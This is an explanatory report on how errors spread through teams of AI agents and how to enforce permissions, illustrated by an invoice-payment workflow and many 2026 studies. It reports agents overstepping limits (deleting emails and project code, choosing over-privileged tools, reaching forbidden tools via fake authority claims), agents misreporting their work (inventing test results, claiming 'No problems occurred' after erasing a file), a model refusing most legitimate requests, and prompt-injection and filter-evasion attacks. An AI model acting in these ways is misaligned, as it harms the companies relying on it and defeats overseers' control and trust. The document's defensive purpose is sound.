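Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much worse an error is when several agents share it. They arranged Qwen models in six kinds of team, including a sequence, a vote and a debate, and gave them questions that require facts from several documents. They then compared normal runs with runs that had a planted factual error. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input all agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model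 was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received the error.

The supplier record is a shared input of this kind. If the account number in it is wrong, three agents that look it up there will all get the same wrong account, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

The same paper proposes a way to predict the spread of an error from measurements of single agents, called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). It uses two equations for each agent:

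**x**ᵢₙ = *A***f** and **x**ₒᵤₜ = *M***x**ᵢₙ

Here **f** measures how much the planted error has changed the material that reaches the agent, **x**ᵢₙ how much it has changed the agent's assembled input, and **x**ₒᵤₜ how much it has changed the output. *A* and *M* are matrices because REPA tracks four kinds of error at once. With only one kind, they would be ordinary numbers. If *A* were then 0.9 and *M* were 0.5, the agent would pass on 45 per cent of the change, and about 20 per cent of the original change would remain after a second agent like it. Where several paths lead to the final answer, REPA adds up their contributions.

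REPA was good at ranking situations by how strongly they spread errors. Its predictions correlated with the measured order at 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the intermediate steps. It was hardly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. An organisation could therefore use such measurements to compare two designs, but they are not reliable enough to forecast losses. Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates.

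### The cost of cleaning up

The number of errors is a poor guide to how much work it takes to correct them. Suppose a company uses a script to process 200 invoices a day, and a defective rule in the script produces a wrong record for every invoice in a foreign currency, which is 10 per cent of the total. If the company discovers the problem after five days, 100 of the 1,000 records are wrong. Once someone has identified the defect, a single database query can list them all.

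An agent that makes scattered errors on 2 per cent of 1,000 invoices leaves only 20 wrong records, but staff may have to check every invoice to find them because the errors may have nothing in common. At three minutes per invoice, this takes 50 hours, or two and a half hours per error found. A random sample of 100 invoices has about an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one error, so sampling is a good way to detect the problem. However, the sample will contain only two of the 20 errors on average, so staff cannot rely on it to correct them all.

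Agents can also make systematic errors. In one *AgentCheck* test (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), five agents had to give India's current population after a tool had returned a figure from the 2011 census. Three presented the old figure as current. Similarly, an agent might misread the due date on every invoice from a supplier that writes the month first. Staff who find one error should therefore first check other invoices from the same supplier, with the same layout, or processed by the same model version. They can do this only if the company has recorded those details.

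### Chains, stars and meshes

How quickly an error spreads among agents depends partly on who reads whose output. Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) with small teams of agents built on six popular frameworks. In two frameworks, the agents formed a chain, each passing its work to the next. In two others, they formed a star, with a central agent that assigned tasks and collected results. In the last two, they formed a mesh, in which all agents read the same conversation.

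The researchers planted one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, even though the teams included reviewers. In the sixth, 89 per cent of agents did. In chain layouts, the error spread one agent at a time. In star layouts, it spread to all the workers once the central agent had adopted it, and in mesh layouts it reached every agent within three messages.

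These figures are close to a worst case, because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in most settings, but in 47 per cent in one. Presenting the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix raised the success rate to at least 76 per cent in five of the six frameworks. A misread amount could gain similar authority if it arrives in a field called "verified total".

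Where an error started mattered just as much. In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of the team in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. Errors also contaminated more work when they were corrected later, with an average of one round of contaminated work before a correction at the second step and 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth.

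Xie and colleagues describe the process with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts an error from a message and δ the chance that it later drops it. An error grows at first if

βρ(*A*) > δ

where *A* is now a table showing which agents read which, and ρ(*A*), its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, measures how strongly messages circulate. For five agents who all read one another, ρ(*A*) is 4, and for a central agent with four workers it is 2. For a one-way chain it is 0, so the condition predicts no growth. Yet when the researchers planted a meaningless codeword in a chain of five agents, it reached 92 per cent of them. The condition describes errors that multiply by going round in circles, whereas in a chain an error only has to be passed on.

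An invoice workflow is mostly a chain, so β is the more useful number. Its fitted value for the codeword in the chain was 0.92. At that rate, an error would still be present after five handovers about 66 per cent of the time (0.92⁵).

### When later agents correct errors

Passing work through more agents can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general-knowledge topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. They split the 1,250 answers into single claims and scored them for hallucination (false or unsupported content), partly by comparing them with reference facts and partly by using a language model as judge.

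In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. At the level of single claims, this happened between one agent and the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| **Corrected** | 35.2% |
| **False claim kept** | 21.3% |
| **False claim weakened** | 19.4% |
| **Deleted** | 11.4% |
| **False claim made worse** | 7.3% |
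| **Correct claim spoiled or needlessly removed** | 3.8% |
| **Changed in meaning** | 1.6% |

Factual accuracy nevertheless slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents had removed or damaged some correct content along with the errors.

Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. The averages for each model exactly match those for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA might have scored 0.272 without help from the others. A separate test with the models in different orders suggests that revision itself also helped. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, better than the 0.418 it averaged when it answered first, but worse than chains that ended with LLaMA.

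The difference from Xie and colleagues' results may reflect what the later agents could know. A model may have learned from its training data that the first agent's claim about DNA is false, but that data cannot include what a supplier charged last Tuesday, so the model can correct a misread amount only if it has the invoice or another record to compare. Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this explanation. A single agent with access to retrieved documents had an accuracy of 0.815, against 0.792 for a single agent without them and 0.769 for the three-agent chain.

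### Errors in simulated office work

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied tasks much closer to the invoice workflow. They ran five simulated office workflows a total of 1,158 times, using ten models for each, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3. Because they designed the workflows to allow certain failures, their results show how errors spread but not how common those errors are in real companies.

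One workflow shows how a tentative preference can end up recorded as a decision. At a meeting, a finance manager leans towards a discount that the pricing committee has not approved. Agents then summarise the meeting, update the customer database and write to the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out the manager's reservations. A wrong approval status most often appeared first in the database, where the agent had to choose one of four fixed values. In 50 runs, the database and a later summary contradicted each other. The agent that had to combine them chose the version closer to a firm commitment in 41 of those runs and never pointed out the conflict.

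In 60 of the 96 runs with an error at some handover, a later step corrected the error or stopped the run before the customer received a false statement. But in 35 of those 60, this depended on a single decision by the sales agent about whether to send the email.

In another workflow, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of an employee. The specialist could read confidential records that the employee was not allowed to see. It disclosed restricted information in 73 of 90 runs, and the assistant forwarded it in 70 of those. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see but never did. The second agent added almost no protection because neither agent had the employee's permissions in its context.

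In a third workflow, agents bid to review a contract with a clause that broke company policy. Only the legal agent had access to the policy, but another agent won the review in 149 of 240 runs. The legal agent caught the clause in 84 per cent of its reviews, compared with 35 per cent for the generalist agent that received most of the contracts. Removing time pressure reduced wrong assignments from 23 in 30 runs to six in 30. Even so, only six of the 240 runs failed at every stage through to approval. In the others, a reviewer found the clause, the summary kept some warning, or the approval step stopped the contract.

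The simple formula would miss one of the failures. In a customer-service workflow, each agent could pay a customer up to $20 in compensation without asking, but the total for a customer was not supposed to exceed $40 a quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, several agents together exceeded the quarterly limit. Each payment was within the agent's authority, so *e* would be zero. The same thing could happen in accounts payable if a supplier splits a large bill into invoices that each fall below the approval limit.

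Four of the five main failures occurred with all ten models. Using a different model as the checker may therefore help less than expected if both models receive the same incomplete information.

### Where to place the checks

In the ten-step example, one check at the end that stops 80 per cent of faulty invoices would let through errors in 3.7 per cent of all invoices (18.3 × 0.2), about the same as the 3.9 per cent with a check after every step. A single final check may therefore be enough for the payment alone. By then, however, a wrong bank account may already be in the supplier record, where other invoices will use it. It makes sense to concentrate checks at the steps with the highest error rates, before any change to a record that other work relies on, and before anything leaves the company.

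| Route | Check | Error to plant in a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong value passed on** | Compare the amount with the PDF and the purchase order | Two swapped digits in the extracted total |
| **Wrong record reused** | Confirm a new bank account before saving it | An old account number in the supplier record |
| **Reviewer bypassed** | Let code choose the reviewer by amount and type of invoice | An unusual invoice labelled "routine" |
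| **Side effect repeated** | Look for an earlier payment of the same invoice | A lost confirmation after a test payment |

A check has to use evidence that the earlier step did not produce. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, agents reviewed a false explanation of a technical failure. The reviewer reached the wrong conclusion in all 42 runs where it opened none of the original records, and in 18.5 per cent of the runs where it opened at least one. The agents chose whether to open the records, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of doing so, but a workflow can remove that choice by requiring the evidence before it accepts a decision.

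A check also has to be able to stop the work. Xie and colleagues tested a system that splits each message into claims, checks them and sends back any that are contradicted. Depending on the mode, it kept the planted error out of the final result in 89 to 94 per cent of runs, while asking agents to review their own messages worked in only 32 per cent. When the researchers kept detection on but switched off blocking, the figure fell to 3.1 per cent, barely above the 2.2 per cent with no protection. A check can also block too much. One competing guard kept the error out in 79 per cent of runs, but only 11 per cent of runs produced a correct, usable result.

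Ma and colleagues had AI agents diagnose the failures in their workflows and add checks where each failure began. In the compensation workflow, for example, software added up all earlier payments before allowing another. The original failures recurred in only three of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. The new runs used only one model. A fresh audit of them found 30 other problems, so the rest of a workflow still needs checking after one point is repaired.

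### Testing the checks with planted errors

It is hard to tell from ordinary operation what share of errors a check catches, because nobody counts the ones it misses. Planting known errors solves this problem. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the idea to Netflix, whose engineers deliberately caused failures in running systems to see whether the systems would keep working, a practice called chaos engineering. For payments, it is safer to plant the errors in a test copy of the workflow.

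Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck plants errors under controlled conditions. It first runs the agent normally and records every tool response. It then repeats the task with the recorded responses but changes one of them, for example by substituting an outdated figure. After the developer tries a fix, AgentCheck plants the same error again to test whether the fix works.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 such cases. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of every ten cases with visible faults such as time-outs and refused access, but only 4.2 to 5.2 of every ten with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on time-outs from three in ten to ten in ten, but left its score on outdated data at three or four. The researchers wrote the data cases themselves, and the agents ran on fairly modest models, so stronger ones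 may do better. A company's tests should still include plausible wrong values as well as broken connections.

For the invoice workflow, a test could go as follows:

1. Copy a few hundred past invoices with known correct results into an environment that cannot make real payments.
2. Plant one error in each of some of them, in the PDF, the supplier record or the output of a step. Leave the rest unchanged.
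3. Run the workflow and note which check stopped each error and which records it had already reached.
4. Count how many unchanged invoices the checks stopped by mistake.

Planting more errors makes the estimate of *c* more precise. If a check catches 40 of 50, the best estimate of *c* is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. In the ten-step example, the chance of a surviving error could then be from 2.2 to 6.4 per cent. If the check catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74 and 85 per cent.

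The unchanged invoices matter because false alarms can wear out the staff who handle them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and a check catches 16 of them but also stops 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones. Staff then receive 65 warnings, only about a quarter of them real, and may start approving invoices without looking. Planting a few errors among the invoices they review would show whether this is happening.

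## Setting permissions the agent cannot override

The checks in the previous sections mostly look for errors in work an agent has already done. Permissions limit which actions the agent can take, including actions nobody thought to check for. They are reliable only if software outside the model enforces them.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) report in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, mistakenly deleted emails belonging to a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, so the director presumably knew how to instruct one. But the agent was able to delete the emails because its permissions included deletion. If it had only been able to read and label messages, the attempt would have produced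 an error and left the emails in place.

Instructions fail for several reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 38 of them, the model did not follow a user's instruction. One agent explained that it concentrates on the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long session, so even a better model could not have followed it.

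In another 21 reports, the model followed instructions that someone had hidden in a file, web page or other material it was processing. This is called prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain a line saying that the supplier has a new bank account and that the company has already approved the change. The model receives this line as text, just as it receives the company's own rules, and it may act on the line instead of the rules.

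### An experiment with forbidden tools

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested whether listing the permitted tools in the prompt is enough to stop a model from using others. The experiment had 507 tools for services such as Stripe and Slack, and each tool had a label for its field, such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, an agent with a role in one field received a request that called for a tool from another. Some requests named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, and others claimed special authority or began with a harmless step.

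Three models did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, they saw the tools from both fields and received no guidance. In the second, they saw the same tools, and the prompt listed the permitted ones by name and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy, a program placed between the agent and the tools, removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The models chose a forbidden tool in this share of tasks:

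| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without guidance, it chose a forbidden tool in 96 per cent of such tasks. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and the model selected the refund tool. With the list in the prompt, it still chose a forbidden tool in 22 per cent of these tasks.

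Even Llama's 4 per cent is too high when an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded requests has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96²⁰).

The zeros in the last column follow from the design. A model cannot pick a tool that is missing from its list, and if it produces the name of a hidden tool anyway, the proxy checks the call again and refuses it. This guarantee holds only if the digital pass that states the agent's role is genuine, nobody has tampered with the register of tools, and the labels and the rules for each role are correct. Uppala notes that the proxy does not protect against an agent that hands its work to another agent with broader permissions.

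The percentages for prompts are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the software forced the models to call a tool in every task. In a further test, where the models were allowed to call no tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 with only the list in the prompt made no call for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not meet. However, it also completed only 19.3 per cent of legitimate requests, so it may have been avoiding tools in general. Qwen made no call for 35 of the 100 requests with the list and for 86 with the proxy. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may follow such lists better, but the proxy's guarantee does not depend on how well a model follows them.

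### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent may also have several permitted tools for a task, some far more powerful than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones agents choose in 544 scenarios with six tools each. Three tools have limited permissions and three have broader ones, but any of the six can do the job. For instance, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open emails and files.

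Let *p*(*t*) be the level of privilege of tool *t*. Yang and colleagues count the choice of a tool *h* as over-privileged if there is another tool *l* that is sufficient for the task, that the agent has not yet ruled out, and for which

*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*)

The agents had up to five turns, during which the limited tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Six of the 11 models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In the business scenarios, which included finance, Claude 4.6 Sonnet never used an over-privileged tool, while Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than Qwen3-8B, used one in 36.8 per cent.

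Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to a broader tool in 13 scenarios after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. A person might also do this after two tools had failed, but in a company, a brief network fault could lead an agent to use administrator access for a routine job.

General safety training did not stop models from using over-privileged tools. After one model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Instructions to prefer limited tools helped, though less so once those tools began to fail. Training aimed at this habit reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent of scenarios. These were simulations with deliberately interchangeable tools, so the rates in real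 work may be quite different. If a limited tool is sufficient, a company can avoid the problem by not giving the agent the broader one.

### 290 reports of file misuse

The reports Zhong and colleagues collected, dated February 2024 to March 2026, describe what happened when agents with broad access made mistakes on real computers. Most (205) come from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

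Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness without showing any harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work. Many reports have several causes, so these counts overlap:

| Where the failure lay | Reports | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
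| **Model** | 168 | Pursued the wrong goal (76); did not follow instructions (56); went beyond the task (50) |
| **Harness** | 218 | Fixed rules that were too loose or too strict (130); shell commands that avoided the rules on other tools (77); filters that misjudged commands (52) |
| **User's review** | 105 | Approved everything automatically (80); approved a request that did not show its effect (31) |

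Some model errors were simple misunderstandings. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.

The harness failures show why it is hard to control an agent by inspecting the text of its commands. Coding agents can use a shell, a tool that runs almost any command on the computer, and many harnesses compare each command with a list of forbidden and permitted patterns. One such list has 122 rules in about 5,600 lines of code. But these filters check only the wording, and many different commands can have the same effect, while one command can have different effects depending on its settings and the files it uses. Office tools have the same problem. If a company blocks a "delete supplier" tool but lets the agent update any field, the agent can still blank out the whole record. The rule has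 to apply to the record, whichever tool the agent uses.

The researchers assessed the damage in the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting and similar changes made up 44 per cent of the cases, deletion 39 per cent and leaks of secrets such as passwords 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

The agents' accounts of what they had done were unreliable. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21 per cent it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11 per cent it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Most users (83 per cent) noticed the harm immediately, but 10 per cent found out only later and 8 per cent never did, mostly because an attack had silently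 copied their passwords or keys.

Of the outcomes known to the researchers, 40 per cent were unrecoverable (23 per cent with total data loss and 17 per cent with partial loss), 29 per cent took considerable work to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. The 40 per cent figure cannot be applied to agents' mistakes in general, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute. The number of uneventful sessions is also unknown, so the study is better evidence of how harm happens than of how often it happens.

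### Identity and delegation

The first step in setting permissions is to give the agent its own account, instead of letting it share a person's login as the Brazilian clinic did. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such sharing has become common and makes it unclear who is accountable. It recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, reports similar guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies.

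A general-purpose system account is not much better. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that a hurried team connects through an existing account with broad permissions. While tidying up data, the agent changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. This could happen without a sophisticated attack.

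The next step is to record who delegated the task and what they were allowed to delegate. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority from the human user through the company that runs the agent to the main agent, its sub-agents (other agents it starts for parts of the task) and finally the tools. They note that a valid credential shows who is making a request, but not whether that person or agent is allowed to make it. Without checking both, an agent with broad access could do things for a user that the user is not allowed to do, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The specialist agent that disclosed confidential records in the simulated office is an example.

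A simple rule prevents this. If *U* is the set of actions that the user may perform, *C* the set that the company allows the agent, and *T* the set that the task needs, the agent should receive only what all three have in common:

*P* = *U* ∩ *C* ∩ *T*

If a clerk may read all supplier records but not approve payments, an agent working for the clerk cannot approve payments either, even if the company lets the same agent approve them for the finance manager. When an arriving invoice starts the workflow automatically, the record should name the manager who authorised the workflow.

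The organisation should then issue a short-lived credential for the task. Companies often give agents a permanent key because it is the quickest way to get started, but anyone who obtains the key can use it. For an invoice, the credential could cover one supplier and a few operations and expire after 15 minutes. Expiry also means staff do not have to remember to withdraw access, which the US General Services Administration failed to do on time for its retired bots. The harness should hold the credential, since anything in the prompt may end up in the model's output. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such credentials.

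Making a credential expire quickly limits how long a thief can use it, but an agent can do a lot of damage in 15 minutes, so limiting what the credential allows matters more. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access key gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access.

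### Tools, arguments and sub-agents

The tool list should contain only the tools the current step needs. An agent looking for a missing purchase order needs tools to search orders, emails and product descriptions, but not a payment tool. The system that receives the call should still check it, as Uppala's proxy does, in case the model requests a tool that is not on the list.

Limiting which tools an agent can use is not enough when a permitted tool can do harm. Uppala's proxy limits tools by field, so an agent with access to payment tools could still pay the wrong supplier. Code therefore has to check the arguments of each call. Hua and colleagues implement such rules for payments, including a list of approved payees, a maximum for each payment and a limit on the total. These rules, like any other check, should rely on the company's own records, not on evidence from the agent.

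A sub-agent should have no more permissions than the agent that started it. If the main agent may only read records for one supplier, the same restriction should apply to its sub-agents, and their credentials should expire no later than its own. The system that issues credentials has to enforce this, because a model could ask for more. Limits on totals, such as spending, also have to cover the main agent and its sub-agents together. Otherwise an agent with a €1,000 allowance could start five sub-agents and spend €5,000 through them.

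Finally, separate proposing an action from approving it. Accountants have long applied this principle to people, and Parkinson and colleagues apply it to combinations of permissions. They adopt a rule that no session may combine:

- material from untrusted sources,
- access to sensitive data,
- a way to send information out or change something.

An invoice agent that does the whole job breaks this rule because it reads documents from strangers, sees bank details and can make payments. The company can split the work so that the model reading the PDF has no other tools and passes on only fixed fields, such as the amount and order number. Under Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, a session that has held one of these permissions still counts as having it after the permission ends, because what the agent has read remains in its context. The rule cannot be used to track information that passes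 to an unrelated agent. A forged account number could also still be passed on in a correctly formatted field, which is another reason for the payment script to take the number from the supplier record.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The earlier division of the workflow let an agent search for missing orders and left payments to a script. Suppose the company now wants the agent to request payments too, with the script still carrying them out. The policy could look like this, with amounts that each company would set for itself:

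| Request | Rule | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| **Read invoices, orders and supplier records** | Allowed for the current invoice, without changes | Database |
| **Match an invoice to an order** | The agent proposes; code compares supplier, currency and amount, and a person confirms | Matching script |
| **Change a supplier's address** | The agent proposes; a person confirms | Supplier database |
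| **Change a supplier's bank account** | The agent may only report a difference; a person handles the change | Supplier database |
| **Pay up to €1,000** | Automatic within the limits below | Payment system |
| **Pay more than €1,000 and up to €10,000** | One person approves | Payment system |
| **Pay more than €10,000** | Two people approve | Payment system |
| **Write to a supplier** | Standard text, to the address on file | Email system |
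| **Anything else, including deleting records or changing this policy** | Refused | Every system the agent can reach |

Let *a* be the amount of a payment, *S* the total the agent has paid this supplier in the past 30 days, and *D* the total it has paid to all suppliers today. The system makes the payment automatically only if

*a* ≤ €1,000, *S* + *a* ≤ €5,000 and *D* + *a* ≤ €20,000

The invoice must also have a confirmed order and no earlier payment. The second limit deals with suppliers who split their bills. If one sends eight invoices of €750 for a job worth €6,000, the first six go through and bring the total to €4,500. The seventh would raise it to €5,250, so it goes to a person. The payment system has to reserve each amount when it checks it, because otherwise two requests arriving together could both be checked against the same old total and pass.

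The agent has no permission to change bank accounts, so it cannot both change an account and pay it. The same fraud could still succeed indirectly if a forged invoice led the agent to report a new account, a busy clerk saved it, and the agent then paid it. The payment system should therefore require someone other than the clerk who saved a new account to approve the first payment to it, whatever the amount. In a company with several agents, the ban on changing accounts has to cover every agent working on the same task, because duties are not separated if one agent can change accounts and another can pay them, even if the agents have different names.

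### What human approval adds

A human approver can know things that aren't in the company's systems. The buyer may remember that half the delivery was damaged, or a clerk may find it odd that a long-standing supplier has opened an account abroad. Approval also makes someone responsible for the decision. It may be the only good safeguard for a payment that is hard to check and cannot be recalled.

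Approval loses its value when people have to approve too much. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login requests that the person eventually accepts one. Users of an agent that constantly asks for permission can develop the same habit without any attacker. In 80 of the 290 reports, users or their settings had approved the agent's actions automatically, and Zhong and colleagues note that the alternative was often hundreds of requests in a session.

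Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its programming agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless. But if nearly every request deserved approval, the agent probably did not need to ask about the harmless ones.

The reviewer's workload also matters. If a company handles 200 invoices a day and someone spends 30 seconds approving each of the six steps for every invoice, the approvals take ten hours a day. If only 20 invoices need a decision, the reviewer can spend three minutes on each, which leaves time to open the PDF, and finish in one hour.

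Reviewers need to see what an action will do. In 31 of the 290 reports, they saw a command whose effect was unclear, and even a short, routine-looking one can run a script with anything in it. For a payment, the approval screen should show:

- the supplier, amount and currency, next to the original invoice and the order;
- the account that will receive the money, and when and by whom it last changed;
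- earlier payments on the same invoice or order;
- the reason the payment needs approval, such as a new account or a total near the limit.

The screen should take these facts from the company's records rather than from the agent's summary, since agents often fail to notice or report their own mistakes. It should also never ask for a password. NIST warns that agents can use requests for more information to obtain credentials and then act as the user.

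An approval must apply to one exact action. In Hua and colleagues' system, the harness records who approved a call and the arguments they approved. If someone approves an email to one person, the agent cannot use that approval for a different recipient or a changed text. If the amount or account changes after a manager has approved a payment, the payment system should require a new approval, and it should not accept a statement in the agent's conversation that the manager agreed.

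Some decisions can wait until the end of a task. Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's file changes so that the user can review them together. A payment needs a decision before the money leaves, but a person could approve a day's payments in one sitting.

### False refusals, delay and upkeep

Strict permissions sometimes stop legitimate work. A supplier who really has changed banks will wait longer for the first payment. If the policy wrongly stops 3 per cent of 200 invoices a day and each takes ten minutes to sort out, staff lose an hour a day.

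The larger danger is that people respond by switching the protection off. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox did not fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tasks such as running tests, and harnesses then offered to rerun the failed command without protection. One user of the programming agent Cursor disabled its deletion protection to clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. When a limit blocks an agent, the agent should be able to refer the case to a person, for example through a queue that a clerk checks twice a day, so that nobody has to remove the limits to get an invoice processed.

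Software checks add little delay. Uppala's proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds for a typical request, while a model takes half a second to 30 seconds to respond. The proxy was tested on a single computer, and a busy company network would be slower, but the delay would still be short compared with the hours an invoice may wait for a manager.

Hiding tools can also change how well a model works. In Uppala's test with legitimate requests, the proxy never blocked a permitted call. Even so, Llama's success rate rose from 73.6 per cent with all tools visible to 82.1 per cent with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 59.3 to 48.6 per cent. A company should therefore retest its agent after changing the tool list.

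Maintaining the rules is likely to take the most work over time. Suppliers, staff and tools change, and each change can make a rule too loose or too strict. People tend to add permissions when something fails and seldom remove them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's finding that accounts on the cloud services it examined used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Someone has to be responsible for the policy, and every month or so review which requests it refused and which permissions nobody used, then adjust it. Each change should go through the planted-error tests described earlier, including requests that the policy ought to allow.

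Parkinson and colleagues propose to automate part of this. Their agent starts with few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and the agent can see the price before it chooses an action. The price includes a multiplier

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. With one of the three elements listed earlier, φ is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. With two, *s* is 3, and the system always refuses the third. This would encourage an agent to give back access it no longer needs, provided the model takes the price into account. Nobody has yet tested whether it would. The bounds and refusals would still hold if it did not, because separate software enforces them.

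### NIST's agent-identity project

An official model for such a system is not yet available. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) show how existing identity standards can apply to agents inside organisations. The project is meant to produce a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products. They asked the public, among other questions, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

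The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November. The announcement still describes the demonstration project as "planned". NIST has continued its series of blog posts, most recently with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October.

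In mid-November, the status of NCCoE's project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the project page's term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the responses and was accepting further comments without a deadline, but it had not yet published a draft project description. The standards it is considering already exist, so a company can build most of the arrangement described here without waiting for the guide. One of these standards, OAuth 2.0, lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password.

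### When a permitted action is wrong

The main limit of permissions is that an action can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. If an agent matches a €900 invoice to the wrong order from the same supplier for the same amount, and a hurried clerk confirms the match, no rule in the payment system would block the payment. If the email system checks only the recipient's address, an agent allowed to write to suppliers could answer an unusual question from one supplier by disclosing another's prices. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions one of the main unsolved problems in this field. Limiting total payments is comparatively easy because amounts can be added up. It is much harder to define how many harmless-looking facts an agent may disclose before they reveal something confidential.

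Permissions can limit the loss. Under the policy above, the agent can pay out at most €20,000 a day without a person's approval. If staff compare payments with deliveries every five working days, automatic payments could cost the company up to €100,000 before anyone notices a problem. Daily comparisons would reduce that to €20,000. Lowering the daily limit to €4,000 would have the same effect, but many more invoices would need a person's approval.

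## Keeping records that others can check

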